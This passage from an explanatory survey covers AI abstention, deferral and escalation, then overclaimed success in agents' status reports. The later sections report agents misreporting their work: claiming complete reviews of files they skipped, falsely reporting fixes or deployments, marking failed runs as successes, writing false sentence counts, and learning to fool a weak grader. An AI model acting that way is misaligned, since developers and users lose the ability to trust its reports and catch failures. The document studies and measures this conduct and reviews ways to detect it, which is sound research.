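| False premise | 55.6% | 59.3% | 66.7% | 51.9% |
| Outdated information | 73.2% | 35.7% | 19.6% | 71.4% |

The three newer models still answered about a third of the mathematics problems with missing information and between a third and 44% of the questions with false premises. The samples seem to have been small, since every score for subjective questions is a multiple of one fourteenth. The low scores on questions about outdated information may not show overconfidence. AbstentionBench treats these questions as unanswerable because their answers changed after the training data for the models it first tested was collected, but newer models may have learned the new answers.

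The choice of starting model mattered more than the method of abstention training when Pan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B with five methods, including R-Tuning, TruthRL and TIAR. Llama abstained on 61% to 66% of the mathematics problems with missing information, and Qwen on 93% to 98%. On the false-premise dataset, Llama abstained on 46% to 47% and Qwen on 70% to 90%, though nearly 30% of Qwen's abstentions there were unjustified. All the training questions had answers, so neither model was trained on unanswerable ones. Without scores for the models before this training, we can't tell how much of Qwen's skill came from being trained to abstain on factual questions it couldn't answer.

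## Handing a case to a person or a stronger model

A system that abstains leaves the question unanswered, while one that defers passes it to a person or another model. The recipient can also be wrong, so deferral can do harm if the recipient is worse at the case than the system. A confidence threshold doesn't guard against this, because it accounts only for the system's own chance of being right.

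### When passing a case on pays

Let $p$ be the probability that the model's answer is right and $q$ the probability that the recipient's answer to the same question would be right. A wrong answer costs $L$ and asking the recipient costs $\gamma$. Keeping the case has an expected cost of $L(1-p)$, and passing it on costs $\gamma + L(1-q)$. Passing it on is cheaper when

$$p < q - \frac{\gamma}{L}$$

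Chow's rule for abstention gives the same threshold if the recipient is always right ($q = 1$). The threshold of 0.85 for the shop's chatbot, where an error costs £40 and a referral to staff costs £6, relied on this unstated assumption.

Now suppose the chatbot has a 65% chance of being right about a refund, and the only employee on duty gets such questions right 55% of the time. With a fixed threshold of 80%, the chatbot would pass the question on, even though the employee is more likely to get it wrong. Passing it on costs £24 on average, including the referral, and keeping it costs £14. The right threshold here is 0.55 − 6/40 = 0.40, so the chatbot should keep the question rather than pass it on. Passing it on would be cheaper only if the employee were right more than 80% of the time. If it costs the shop only £10 to tell the customer that it can't answer today, abstaining is the best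 of the three options.

The rule can also make the chatbot hand over questions it would probably get right. If a supervisor is right 99% of the time and costs £1 to ask, the threshold is 96.5%, so the chatbot should hand over even a question it has a 90% chance of getting right.

The recipient's average accuracy is a poor guide to $q$, because cases that are hard for a model are often hard for the recipient too. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) had a small and a larger coding model attempt the same 257 programming tasks. The larger model solved 81% of the tasks overall, but only 56% of those the small model failed, compared with about 96% of those the small model solved.

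With several possible recipients, the system should choose the one with the lowest expected cost. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, also let the system choose what extra information to buy for the recipient, such as search results. The system compares every combination of recipient and information by its expected error cost plus the fees. For example, a junior clerk might cost £6 to ask and be wrong 30% of the time, or 5% of the time with the customer's order history, which costs £2 to retrieve. A senior clerk costs £10 and is wrong 15% of the time either way. If each error costs £40, the expected total without the history is £16 for the senior clerk and £18 for the junior one. Buying the history lowers the junior clerk's total to £10, so the case should go to the junior clerk instead.

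### Training the predictor and the handover rule together

A developer can estimate $p$ and $q$ separately and then apply the rule. Learning to defer instead trains the predictor and the handover rule as one system. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced this approach in 2018, but minimizing their loss function did not guarantee the best handover rule, even with unlimited data. Mozannar and Sontag found a loss function with that guarantee in 2020.

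Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, set out the standard version. A classifier $h$ predicts a label for the input $x$, and a rejector $r$ outputs 1 to defer and 0 to keep the case. With $y$ for the correct label and $m$ for the expert's answer, the aim is to minimize the average of

$$(1-r(x))\,\mathbb{1}[h(x)\neq y] + r(x)\,\mathbb{1}[m\neq y]$$

The loss for a system that can defer counts the errors of whoever makes the decision, whether the classifier or the expert. Ignoring fees, the best rejector defers when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's top label.

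Gradient methods can't minimize this quantity directly because it jumps between 0 and 1. Mozannar and Sontag's loss therefore treats "defer" as one more label. The network gives every label a score, and softmax turns the scores into shares $s$. Each training example has the loss

$$-\ln s_y - \mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\ln s_{\text{defer}}$$

The first term rewards assigning a large share to the correct label. The second rewards assigning a large share to deferring, but only on examples the expert got right.

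Suppose the refund case has two possible labels, "refund due" and "no refund due". For inputs like this one, the first is correct 65% of the time and the second 35%, and the employee is right 55% of the time. The average loss is lowest when the shares for the two labels and for deferring are in the proportions 0.65 to 0.35 to 0.55, which gives 0.42, 0.23 and 0.35. "Refund due" has the largest share, so the system answers. If the employee were right 90% of the time, the shares would be 0.34, 0.18 and 0.47, and the system would defer.

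Joint training has an advantage when the classifier is too small to learn everything, since it can concentrate on the cases that the expert doesn't handle well. But Montreuil and colleagues show that a natural way of training the choice of recipient together with the choice of extra information, multiplying a training loss for one by a training loss for the other, can pick the wrong recipient. Suppose expert A has an expected loss of 0.10 without extra information and 0.90 with it, while expert B has an expected loss of 0.20 either way. One such product favours B, because the 0.90 counts against A even though a sensible system would never give A the extra information.

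The main practical obstacle is collecting the data, because each training example needs the expert's answer as well as the correct label. With several experts, the standard methods require every expert to answer every example, and changing the team usually means retraining.

Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, use conformal prediction instead of training a system to defer. For each image, their program uses held-out examples to turn an existing classifier's output into a set of plausible labels, which contains the correct label with a chosen probability. If the set has one label, the program accepts it. If it has several, the program checks each expert's record on those labels and sends the image to whoever has been most accurate at telling them apart. A dermatologist with a mediocre overall record can therefore get the cases that could be either melanoma or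 a harmless mole, if she is the best at distinguishing the two.

On everyday photographs (CIFAR-10), the conformal method used 1,500 answers per expert, compared with 50,000 for four learned methods, and its accuracy was on average 0.29 percentage points below the best of them. On images of skin lesions, it used 840 answers per expert, compared with 8,000 for the learned methods, and had the highest accuracy with two of the three classifiers. It took seconds to set up, while the learned methods took 10 to 40 minutes.

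The abstract reports a reduction of up to 91.3% in expert answers. This compares the conformal method's 1,500 answers with the roughly 17,200 that a learned method needs to overtake it when the learned method's classifier starts from scratch. If the classifier is already trained, the learned method needs about 11,400, and the reduction is 87%. With more data than that, learned deferral performs better on the photographs. It can also pick up patterns that the conformal method ignores, because the conformal method assumes that an expert is equally good at all images of the same class. The experiment hardly tested this assumption, because Bary and colleagues generated the photograph experts' training answers from error rates for each class, so there was no finer pattern to learn.

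### Escalating in the middle of an answer

A language model can also hand over partway through an answer. The speech model described earlier decides once, as it starts to speak, whether to hand over. Shaikh's method, published in August 2026, decides again after every token.

The developer first runs the small model on tasks with known outcomes and records a signal at each token, such as the entropy of the next-token probabilities. A program then calculates how much more common each value of the signal is in successful runs than in failed ones.

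During a new task, the program updates its estimate of the chance of success after each token by multiplying the odds by this ratio. If the small model succeeds on 60% of tasks, the odds start at 1.5 to 1. A signal that is twice as common in failed runs halves the odds to 0.75, a probability of 43%. If the next signal is three times as common in failed runs, the odds drop to 0.25, or 20%. The calculation can count the same evidence twice because it treats the signals as independent, and those from neighbouring tokens are not.

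After each update, the program compares the estimate with a threshold. If the estimate is higher, the small model writes the next token. If it is lower, the small model stops, and the program sends the larger model the question, the partial reasoning, and any tool results or retrieved documents. It sends these as text because one model usually can't use a different model's internal activations.

At the last token, the threshold is $q - \gamma/L$, the deferral rule from above. Before that, the best threshold is higher when stopping would save more in token costs, and lower when waiting would bring more evidence. In Shaikh's simulation, the larger model is right 90% of the time and an escalation costs 15% as much as an error, so the final threshold is 0.75. The best thresholds before the last token were 0.02 to 0.08, because each further token cost very little. A simpler rule that ignores future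 evidence started with a threshold of 0.83, above the initial estimate of 0.6, and escalated 62% of tasks at the first token. Overall, it escalated 68% of tasks and reached 93.4% accuracy, while the best thresholds escalated 40% and reached 96.0%. A single constant threshold, tuned by trial and error, did almost as well as the best thresholds, with 95.8% accuracy at the same cost.

The test on the 257 programming tasks used a constant threshold and a simpler estimate, a logistic regression on running averages of three token signals. The estimate's AUROC rose from 0.51 at the start of an answer to 0.76 at the end, so stopping early means deciding on weaker evidence. The system escalated 37% of the tasks at a threshold of 0.5, on average 29% of the way through the answer. Accuracy rose from 62.3% for the small model alone to 74.7% with escalation.

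A rival system that let the small model finish before deciding reached 75.0%, but the two models together generated 1.41 times as many tokens as the small model alone. With early stopping, they generated 0.98 times as many, which Shaikh describes as "essentially the junior's own compute". This understates the computation, because each token from the larger model, which has 7 billion parameters against 1.5 billion, takes about five times as much. If the answers are of similar length, early stopping uses roughly twice as much computation as the small model alone and deciding afterwards uses about three times as much, so early stopping still saves about a third.

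Escalation fails when the small model's wrong answers look like right ones. In another simulation, Shaikh gave 30% of the failing tasks the signals of successful ones. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the escalation rate fell from 47% to 37%, even though the system needed just as much help.

### Asking the user

Some questions should go back to the user because nobody else has the missing information. A stronger model is no better than a weak one at guessing the dog's weight in the prednisone example. A low confidence score can result from either a difficult task or an unclear request, so the score alone isn't enough to decide whom to ask.

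In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) prompts an agent to give two separate scores at each step, one for its confidence that the next action will help and one for its uncertainty about the request. The uncertainty score is 0 if the request has exactly one correct reading, 0.5 if it leaves open something the user probably cares about, and 1 if critical details are missing. At 0.5 or above, the agent must ask for clarification instead of acting. For example, a request for "a shirt" without a size or colour should trigger a question even if searching the shop is easy.

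Matsnev tested five models in a simulated online shop and a text-based household simulator. Half of the tasks were missing a detail, such as the colour of a product or the place to put a mug. If the agent asked about one of these tasks, it received the full request. The main measure was F1, calculated here for requests for clarification rather than abstentions. In the household tasks, the two separate scores gave an average F1 of 0.68, which was 73% higher than with a single confidence score and 36% higher than with a single score that the agent could look back on at later steps.

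But when half of the requests are unclear, an agent that always asks has an F1 of 0.67 even though it is right only half the time, so accuracy is more informative here. Averaged over the five models, the decision whether to ask was right in 68% of the household tasks and 49% of the shopping tasks. In the shopping tasks, GPT-5.1 asked about only a tenth of the unclear requests. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty is therefore better than using a single score, but the resulting decisions were no better than chance in the shopping tasks.

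The extra instructions may also distract from the task. Average success over all benchmarks fell from 28.6% with a single score to 27.0% with two. Matsnev attributes the decline to the longer prompt, but with about 2,500 runs per method, a difference of this size could be chance. The action confidence stayed far too high with every prompt. GPT-5.1's expected calibration error ranged from 0.24 to 0.66, so a developer would have to correct that score before using it as $p$ in the deferral rule.

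### What the recipient sees

A handover can include the case alone, the case with a provisional answer, or the case with a provisional answer and the reasons for doubting it. A person who sees only the case has to judge it independently, but repeats work the model has already done. A provisional answer saves effort but may pull the person towards a mistake. Reasons for doubt can direct the person's attention to the passage that matters. Leaving out the provisional answer can also influence the recipient, who may conclude that the case is hard.

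Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, built a system in which a language model with 13 billion parameters reads a radiologist's report on a spinal MRI scan and decides whether a particular part of the spine is narrowed. The model writes a probability, the best reason for thinking the part is narrowed and the best reason against. A small classifier reads the model's activations and produces a second probability. The system defers the cases in which its probability is closest to 0.5, and shows the person who receives them the model's prediction and both reasons.

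In a pilot study, 20 biomedical researchers who did not specialize in spinal disorders judged the 30 most uncertain of 540 test cases. They first answered each case without help. When a participant's answer differed from the model's, the participant saw the model's guidance and could revise the answer. All 20 became more accurate with guidance, and on average they did better than the model alone. Whether they changed their answers depended on whether the model was right, so they did not simply defer to it.

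The study does not show which part of the guidance helped, because no group learned only that the model disagreed, without seeing its reasons. The disagreement alone may have prompted a second look. Participants also committed to an answer before they saw the model's, which protected against anchoring. A clinic that shows the guidance straight away would lose this protection. The guidance appeared only when the participant and the model disagreed, so it could not correct errors they shared.

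Passing a smaller model's partial reasoning to a larger model could likewise save the larger model work or lead it into the same mistake. Shaikh's coding test can't show which happens, because the larger model attempted every task once, whether or not the system escalated it, and the test took the larger model's results from those attempts.

### Queues, fatigue and changing skill

The simple rule uses a fixed cost of asking and a fixed accuracy for the recipient. Both change over a working day.

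When experts are busy, each new case also delays the ones behind it. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, include this delay in the cost. They assume that the expert is always right, so a system should defer when its accuracy is below

$$\tau(b) = 1 - \frac{M(b)}{L}$$

where $b$ is the number of cases waiting and $M(b)$ is the review fee plus the expected cost of the extra waiting. In their experiments, an error costs 1, a review costs 0.25, each waiting case costs 0.03 per round, and the expert has a 35% chance of finishing a case in any round. For the last question of the day, these costs give a threshold of 0.69 if nobody is waiting, 0.44 if three cases are waiting and 0.27 if five are. An answer with a 50% chance of being right should go to the expert when the queue is empty and stay with the model when three cases are ahead of it. Earlier in the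 day the thresholds are lower still, because a new case can also hold up questions that haven't arrived yet.

The system may have to learn how accurate it is while in use, and it gets feedback only on the cases it defers, once an expert has reviewed them. If the first few reviews of a certain kind of answer go well by chance, the system may stop deferring such answers and never find out that they are often wrong. Saketos and colleagues avoid this problem by using a cautious lower limit on accuracy, which rises towards the observed rate as reviews accumulate, so the system defers more at first to gather evidence.

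They tested this on three question sets with small Qwen models, measuring confidence by the agreement among 20 sampled answers. On two sets of mathematics problems, agreement tracked accuracy well enough that treating it as a probability was competitive. On medical exam questions, answers with full agreement were right only 79% of the time for one model and 68% for another. Treating agreement as a probability on those questions led to 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best version of the learning method.

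Experts' accuracy can also change during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. If a classifier is right 85% of the time on some kind of case and the expert's accuracy drops from 90% to 80% during a shift, the system should defer those cases to the expert early in the shift and let the classifier decide them later. A rule based on the expert's average of 85% would treat the two as equally accurate throughout the shift, so it would give no reason to switch between them.

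To follow such changes, Mou and colleagues use a recurrent network as the rejector, which carries information from one case to the next. It reads each case together with the expert's most recent known result. They trained it on sequences of 50 photographs with simulated experts, whose accuracy followed the records of three real annotators. Overall accuracy was 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points higher than with ordinary learning to defer. When they replayed the annotators' actual answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the smallest could be due to chance. On chest X-rays, the average AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.84, but the expert was simulated, and the researchers had exaggerated its fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart.

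Most of the improvement came from learning how the expert's performance usually changes over a session. Withholding all feedback on the expert's results lowered performance by at most 0.36 points, and a version with a separate deferral rule for each position in the sequence did about as well as the recurrent network. A hospital whose radiologists tire on a regular schedule might therefore get most of the benefit by using the time of day to decide when to defer. Feedback matters more when the expert departs from the usual pattern. It improved performance by up to 0.58 points during a sudden drop in one annotator's accuracy.

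Even then, the system learns about an expert only from the cases it defers. If it stops deferring to an expert it has rated unreliable, it can't detect when that expert recovers, for example after lunch. Mou and colleagues suggest still sending the expert an occasional case to check for improvement. They also warn that an employer could use the record of hourly accuracy to monitor staff, and recommend using it only to decide when to defer.

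## Overclaimed success in agents' status reports

An agent can hand over a failed task only if it recognizes the failure and reports it. If it reports success instead, as in the double-charge example, nobody has a reason to take over.

A status report is harder to check than a single claim such as a birthday, which anyone with a reference can verify. The report covers dozens of steps, and the evidence for it sits in files, databases and logs that the reader may never open. The agent is also judging its own work. Whether the report is accurate is a separate question from whether the work succeeded. An agent can accurately report that it failed, or it can fix a bug but claim to have run tests that it skipped.

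An agent may report that it has fixed a double-charging bug when customers are still paying twice. It may have known the claim was false because it saw tests fail, or it may have run no tests at all. It may also have made an honest mistake, if the tests passed but didn't cover the affected customers. A log of the agent's commands shows whether it ran the tests and can show that it received failing results. But the log alone doesn't establish intent, because the agent may have lost track of those results in a long session. Most studies therefore count false reports without deciding why the agent made them.

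### How often reports are false

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) checked the claims in 435 reports that agents wrote for developers during real work against the logged commands and outputs that preceded each report. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the log established. The sessions came from developers who chose to log their work on public code, so the rate may differ inside companies.

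The researchers also studied 339 claims that agents retracted after a user challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent overstated what its work had achieved, often after doing real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong branch and reported "Done." Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" when the health check had covered the previous version. A third tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that it would start normally, but the plugin hung on the next attempt. In each case, the evidence supported a narrower claim. For the plugin, Yang and colleagues suggest reporting that it started with the stand-in and that startup in the real program still needs checking.

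Sorting out a false claim took a median of three more user messages and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time. The means were 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes. These figures cover only the false claims that somebody noticed.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) describes a simpler test. The researchers planted defects in sets of files, each set small enough for the model to read in full. They asked agents to review a set, for example in a security audit of a billing service, and to report how they had scoped the review. A program then searched the log for lines that appear in only one file, and counted a file as opened if at least one such line had reached the agent. The table shows the results for 1,140 runs with 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6.

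| Outcome | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32% | 32% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 13% | 77% |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 19% | 42% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 36% | 58% |

Agents skipped at least one file in 68% of the runs, and in 80% of those runs the final report was misleading. The share of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents that admitted skipping files missed the most defects, but their users had a reason to check the work.

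These claims conflict directly with the log, so they don't come from mistaken beliefs about the outside world. But an agent that has opened 30 of 40 files may have lost count, and Smyth and colleagues don't infer intent. The rates they report are for demanding reviews, and they used large sets of files partly because smaller sets didn't reliably produce the behaviour.

In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required agents to delegate parts of the review to subagents or forbade it. Delegation raised the share of runs in which the main agent and its subagents together opened every file, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading, depending on the model. Delegation also adds a source of unchecked claims, because the main agent may repeat whatever a subagent tells it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, as Smyth and colleagues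 quote it, acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

### Asking an agent for its chance of success

A developer could ask for a probability of success instead of a yes-or-no answer. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tried this on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which require changes to several files. One agent attempted each task, and a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, at three points along the way, and after seeing the finished code change. The second agent could read files and their history but couldn't run anything, so an agent that can run tests might judge better.

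| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, told to look for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

Among estimates made after the work, Gemini's had the widest gap between predicted and actual success, at 77% and 22%. Claude's estimate three quarters of the way through was 10 percentage points too low, although the abstract describes all results as overconfident.

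The estimates also did little to separate successful attempts from failed ones. Estimates made after the work had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. Those made before the work had an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.64, slightly better for every model, although the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that plausible-looking code reassures the reviewer. On one task, the agent put the chance of success at 45% beforehand because the fix depended on a setting whose exact name it couldn't look up. After seeing a neat solution, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the solution failed. The drop in estimates during the work wasn't a useful warning either, because it was about as large in successful attempts as in failed ones.

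Telling the reviewer to look for bugs improved its calibration. An agent that has to decide whether a change is correct tends to collect evidence that it is. In one case, the ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition that requested a new field from a database and gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer found that a later function dropped the field and gave the change a 25% chance. The change failed. Across all tasks, the bug-hunting prompt lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

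For GPT, the prompt lowered the reviewer's estimates by nearly the same amount on failed tasks (12 points) as on successful ones (11 points), so it did little to distinguish them. Logistic recalibration of the ordinary estimates gave a far lower ECE, 0.01. For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell more on failed tasks than on successful ones (18 points against 5 for Gemini, and 16 against 8 for Claude). This suggests that the search found real faults, but with 100 tasks neither difference is statistically reliable.

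The bug-hunting estimates were still 20 to 40 points too high on average. Their Brier scores were 0.31 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.26 for Claude, all worse than the 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20 that a reviewer would have scored by ignoring the code and always stating the model's average success rate.

### Detecting false success from the log

If an agent's own estimate is unreliable, its work needs an outside check. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined how often agents report success after a failed run and whether a program can detect those cases.

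The larger of Advani's two sources is tau2-bench, a simulated customer service desk. After each run, a program compares the database with the state that a correct run would have produced. Eight models together failed 1,730 of 9,876 runs. Advani counted a failed run as a false success if the agent's last message contained phrases such as "successfully" or "has been" and no admission such as "I cannot". By this count, false successes made up 45% to 48% of the failures in airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom tasks.

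In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can check the result independently, whereas in the other two domains only the agent can access the system. Independent checks may discourage false claims, though Advani cautions that a single domain with 15 false successes can't establish this. The count also depends only on the agent's wording, so if an agent issued a refund it should have refused, the run counts as a false success even though "your refund has been processed" is true.

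The second source, AppWorld, avoids the problem of wording. Its agents work with simulated personal apps such as email and payments, and finish by writing "success" or "fail" into a database. Of 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, 1,425 were marked as successes, which gives the 75.8% in the abstract. That figure is a share of failures, not of all runs. Advani left out two of the four agent designs because they wrote "success" whenever they finished, and also left out runs that stopped without an entry.

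Someone reading the entry needs to know instead what share of reported successes are false. Agents of the two remaining designs wrote "success" 2,014 times, and 71% of those reports were false. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are now old, and newer ones may do better.

Outside a benchmark, developers usually have no correct database to compare with, so they often have a language model read the log and judge whether the agent finished the task. Advani tried five judge models with five prompts each on tau2-bench. The best combination separated false successes from real ones with an AUROC of 0.64. Adding the list of expected actions to the prompt didn't help.

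Confident wording seems to have misled the judges. Three of them gave runs with phrases such as "has been processed" failure scores 0.27 to 0.36 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than runs with phrases such as "I'm unable to". But the closing message can't fully explain the judges' errors, because removing it raised the best judge's AUROC only from 0.58 to 0.64.

Much simpler programs did better. Advani counted the words and word pairs in each run, gave more weight to those that are rare in other runs, and trained a classifier to recognize false successes from the weighted counts. A classifier made of decision trees had an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks that weren't in its training data.

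Advani also reports that this classifier catches four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge when both flag the same share of runs. The published numbers don't support that comparison. When each flagged 10% of runs, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and half of its alarms were right, while the judge caught 13% and 58% of its alarms were right. The share of false successes among all the runs must then have been

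$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.50}{0.72} \approx 7\% \quad\text{for the classifier and}\quad \frac{0.10 \times 0.58}{0.13} \approx 45\% \quad\text{for the judge.}$$

Advani evidently tested them on different mixtures of runs. If 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can catch at most 22% of the false successes. AUROC doesn't depend on the mixture, so 0.83 against 0.64 is the fairer comparison.

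On AppWorld, the classifier used the sequence of commands to separate false successes from honestly reported failures, with an AUROC of 0.95. The test included no successful runs. The judges were given the same kinds of runs and asked whether the agent had completed its task. The right answer was always "no", so a perfect judge would have given every run the same score, for an AUROC of 0.5. The judges' best result of 0.54 therefore isn't evidence that they can't detect false success.

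The classifiers may not transfer to other work because they learn the vocabulary of their training tasks. A classifier trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse, had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.70. A simpler version recovered to 0.83 after Advani added 100 labelled examples of each outcome from the new domain. On AppWorld, one of the strongest signs of false success was a series of requests for a list of payments, which would mean nothing in other apps. Changing the model matters less, since the tau2-bench classifier averaged 0.91 on models it hadn't been trained on.

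Language models are much better at finding unfaithful claims in an agent's report when they check it one claim at a time. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that splits a report into checkable claims and compares each with the log. In one report, the agent claimed to have built a list with infinite scrolling, but the detector found that the code loads more entries only when the user presses a button. The detector caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When given only a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims, the same model caught 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

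Several things could explain why these results are so much better than those of Advani's judges. GPT-6 Astra is a far stronger model than any of them. The question is also easier, because a log can show that a claim lacks support even when it can't show whether the task succeeded. And the researchers acknowledge that the detector may share some errors with their labels.

### Training confidence on the final outcome

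Checking an agent's finished report comes too late to save the work. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trains an agent to state, with every action, the probability that the whole attempt will succeed. The agent, Qwen2.5-7B, made six attempts at each training task in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator. Each attempt's success or failure becomes the label for every step in it. Besides the reward for completing the task, the agent also receives a Brier reward at each step, based on how close its stated probability is to the outcome. RLCR uses the same reward for single answers, but here the outcome may be dozens of steps away.

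Hathidara trained four variants, which lowered the ECE over all steps from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, while the agent still completed about 20% of its tasks. Much of the improvement came from a general drop in confidence, from an average of 0.48 to between 0.08 and 0.16. Successful attempts end sooner, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to one. An agent that stated 5.7% confidence at every step would have an ECE near zero and a Brier score of 0.054. The trained agents' Brier scores were between 0.044 and 0.054, so the best of them did somewhat better than an agent with that constant confidence.

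The ranking of steps also improved, with the AUROC over the first three steps of each attempt rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Hathidara then asked whether the agent was recognizing hard tasks or attempts that were going wrong. The AUROC over all attempts doesn't separate the two. Suppose an agent succeeds in five of six attempts at an easy task and one of six at a hard one, and always states a confidence of 0.8 on the easy task and 0.2 on the hard one. Its AUROC over all 12 attempts is 0.83, but within each task it is 0.5, because the agent gives successes and failures the same confidence.

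The trained agents resembled this example. Training raised the AUROC over all tasks at the first step, before any feedback from the simulator, from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. Among attempts at the same task, the AUROC at that step was no better than chance. Over the first three steps, the same-task AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, with no reliable improvement in any variant. Only 7 to 13 tasks had both successes and failures before and after training, so the experiment could have missed a small gain. In a second simulator, TextWorld, training improved the comparison between attempts at the same task during the first few steps, but the gain disappeared over the full attempt.

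An agent trained this way could help decide at the outset which tasks to pass to a person or a stronger model. It would be less useful for a status report, because the reader already knows the task and wants to know whether this attempt worked.

### Rewarding an honest report separately

Smyth and colleagues suspect that training encourages overclaiming. Doing the work takes more effort as tasks get longer, but claiming to have done it still takes little, so a grader that rewards reports for looking complete will reward false ones. They didn't test this explanation.

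Developers have started to measure the problem in their own models. Smyth and colleagues report that the system cards Anthropic released with its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims". In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it found in coding work.

After its o3 model made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI trained models to admit failure by giving them impossible tasks and rewarding them when they did so. The three GPT-5.6 models that Smyth and colleagues tested came out later, yet 94% of their incomplete file reviews were misleading. The training didn't solve the problem for file reviews, but we can't tell how much it helped without testing a version that skipped it.

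OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a different approach, in which a system message prompts the model for a second output, the confession, after it has answered. In the confession, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether its answer followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty only, and this score never affects the reward for the answer.

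Suppose an agent would earn one point for an invented test result and nothing for admitting that it ran no tests. With a single reward, the agent scores higher by inventing the result. With a separate reward for confessing, it keeps the point for the invented result and earns another for admitting that it made the result up. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line, except that the offender also keeps the proceeds (passage reproduced by the blogger Willison, 2026).

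OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. In one, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It wrote in its reasoning that exact counts would be hard and that it should approximate. It then put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, regardless of the actual length. This comes close to a knowingly false claim, since the model had already written down its doubt. In the confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

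On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI defines this rate as a share of all responses, so the share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher. For example, if a model broke its instructions in 20% of responses, a 4.4% rate would mean that it hid or overlooked 22% of its violations.

In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader to score both the main answer and the confession. The model learned to fool the grader in its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate as training went on. According to OpenAI, this happened because an honest account is usually easier to produce than an invented one that passes the grader's checks. That advantage depends on the grader, because a false claim of full compliance that it can't detect gets the same reward as a true confession. False status reports are also hardest to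 catch when the work is too long or too technical for the grader to check. OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept and used it only in small-scale training.

Nearly all the missed violations occurred because the model misunderstood the instructions or hadn't noticed its mistake. Confessions can therefore expose claims the model has reason to doubt, including claims it never checked, but they can't correct an honest misjudgement. They also don't change the original report, so the developer in the double-charge example would still read "Fixed. All tests pass" unless the product requested a confession and showed it to her.

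## How users respond to expressed uncertainty

Researchers test how people respond to expressed uncertainty by showing them a system's answers with and without a confidence score, shaded words or a hedge. In the double-charge example, the developer might read that the repair is 60% likely to work. The experiments measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse.

Researchers usually measure trust, which is an attitude, by asking people how reliable they find the system and whether they would use it again. Agreement is the share of questions on which a person's final answer matches the system's. Checking is what people do to verify an answer, such as opening a linked source or searching the web. Accuracy is the share of people's final answers that are correct.

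A signal can change one of these without changing the others. The developer may trust the agent less after reading "60%" but still release its change. She may run the tests and misread the output. She may also reject a correct fix, which means she agrees with the agent less often and ends up worse off.

### When less agreement helps

Reduced reliance means people follow the system less often. Appropriate reliance means they accept its correct answers and reject its incorrect ones, so whether reduced reliance is more appropriate depends on which answers they stop following.

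With yes-or-no questions, the effect on accuracy is easy to calculate, because anyone who rejects a wrong answer ends up with the right one. If a system is right on a share $p$ of questions, and a signal lowers agreement by $d_R$ on its right answers and by $d_W$ on its wrong ones, the user's accuracy changes by

$$(1-p)\,d_W - p\,d_R$$

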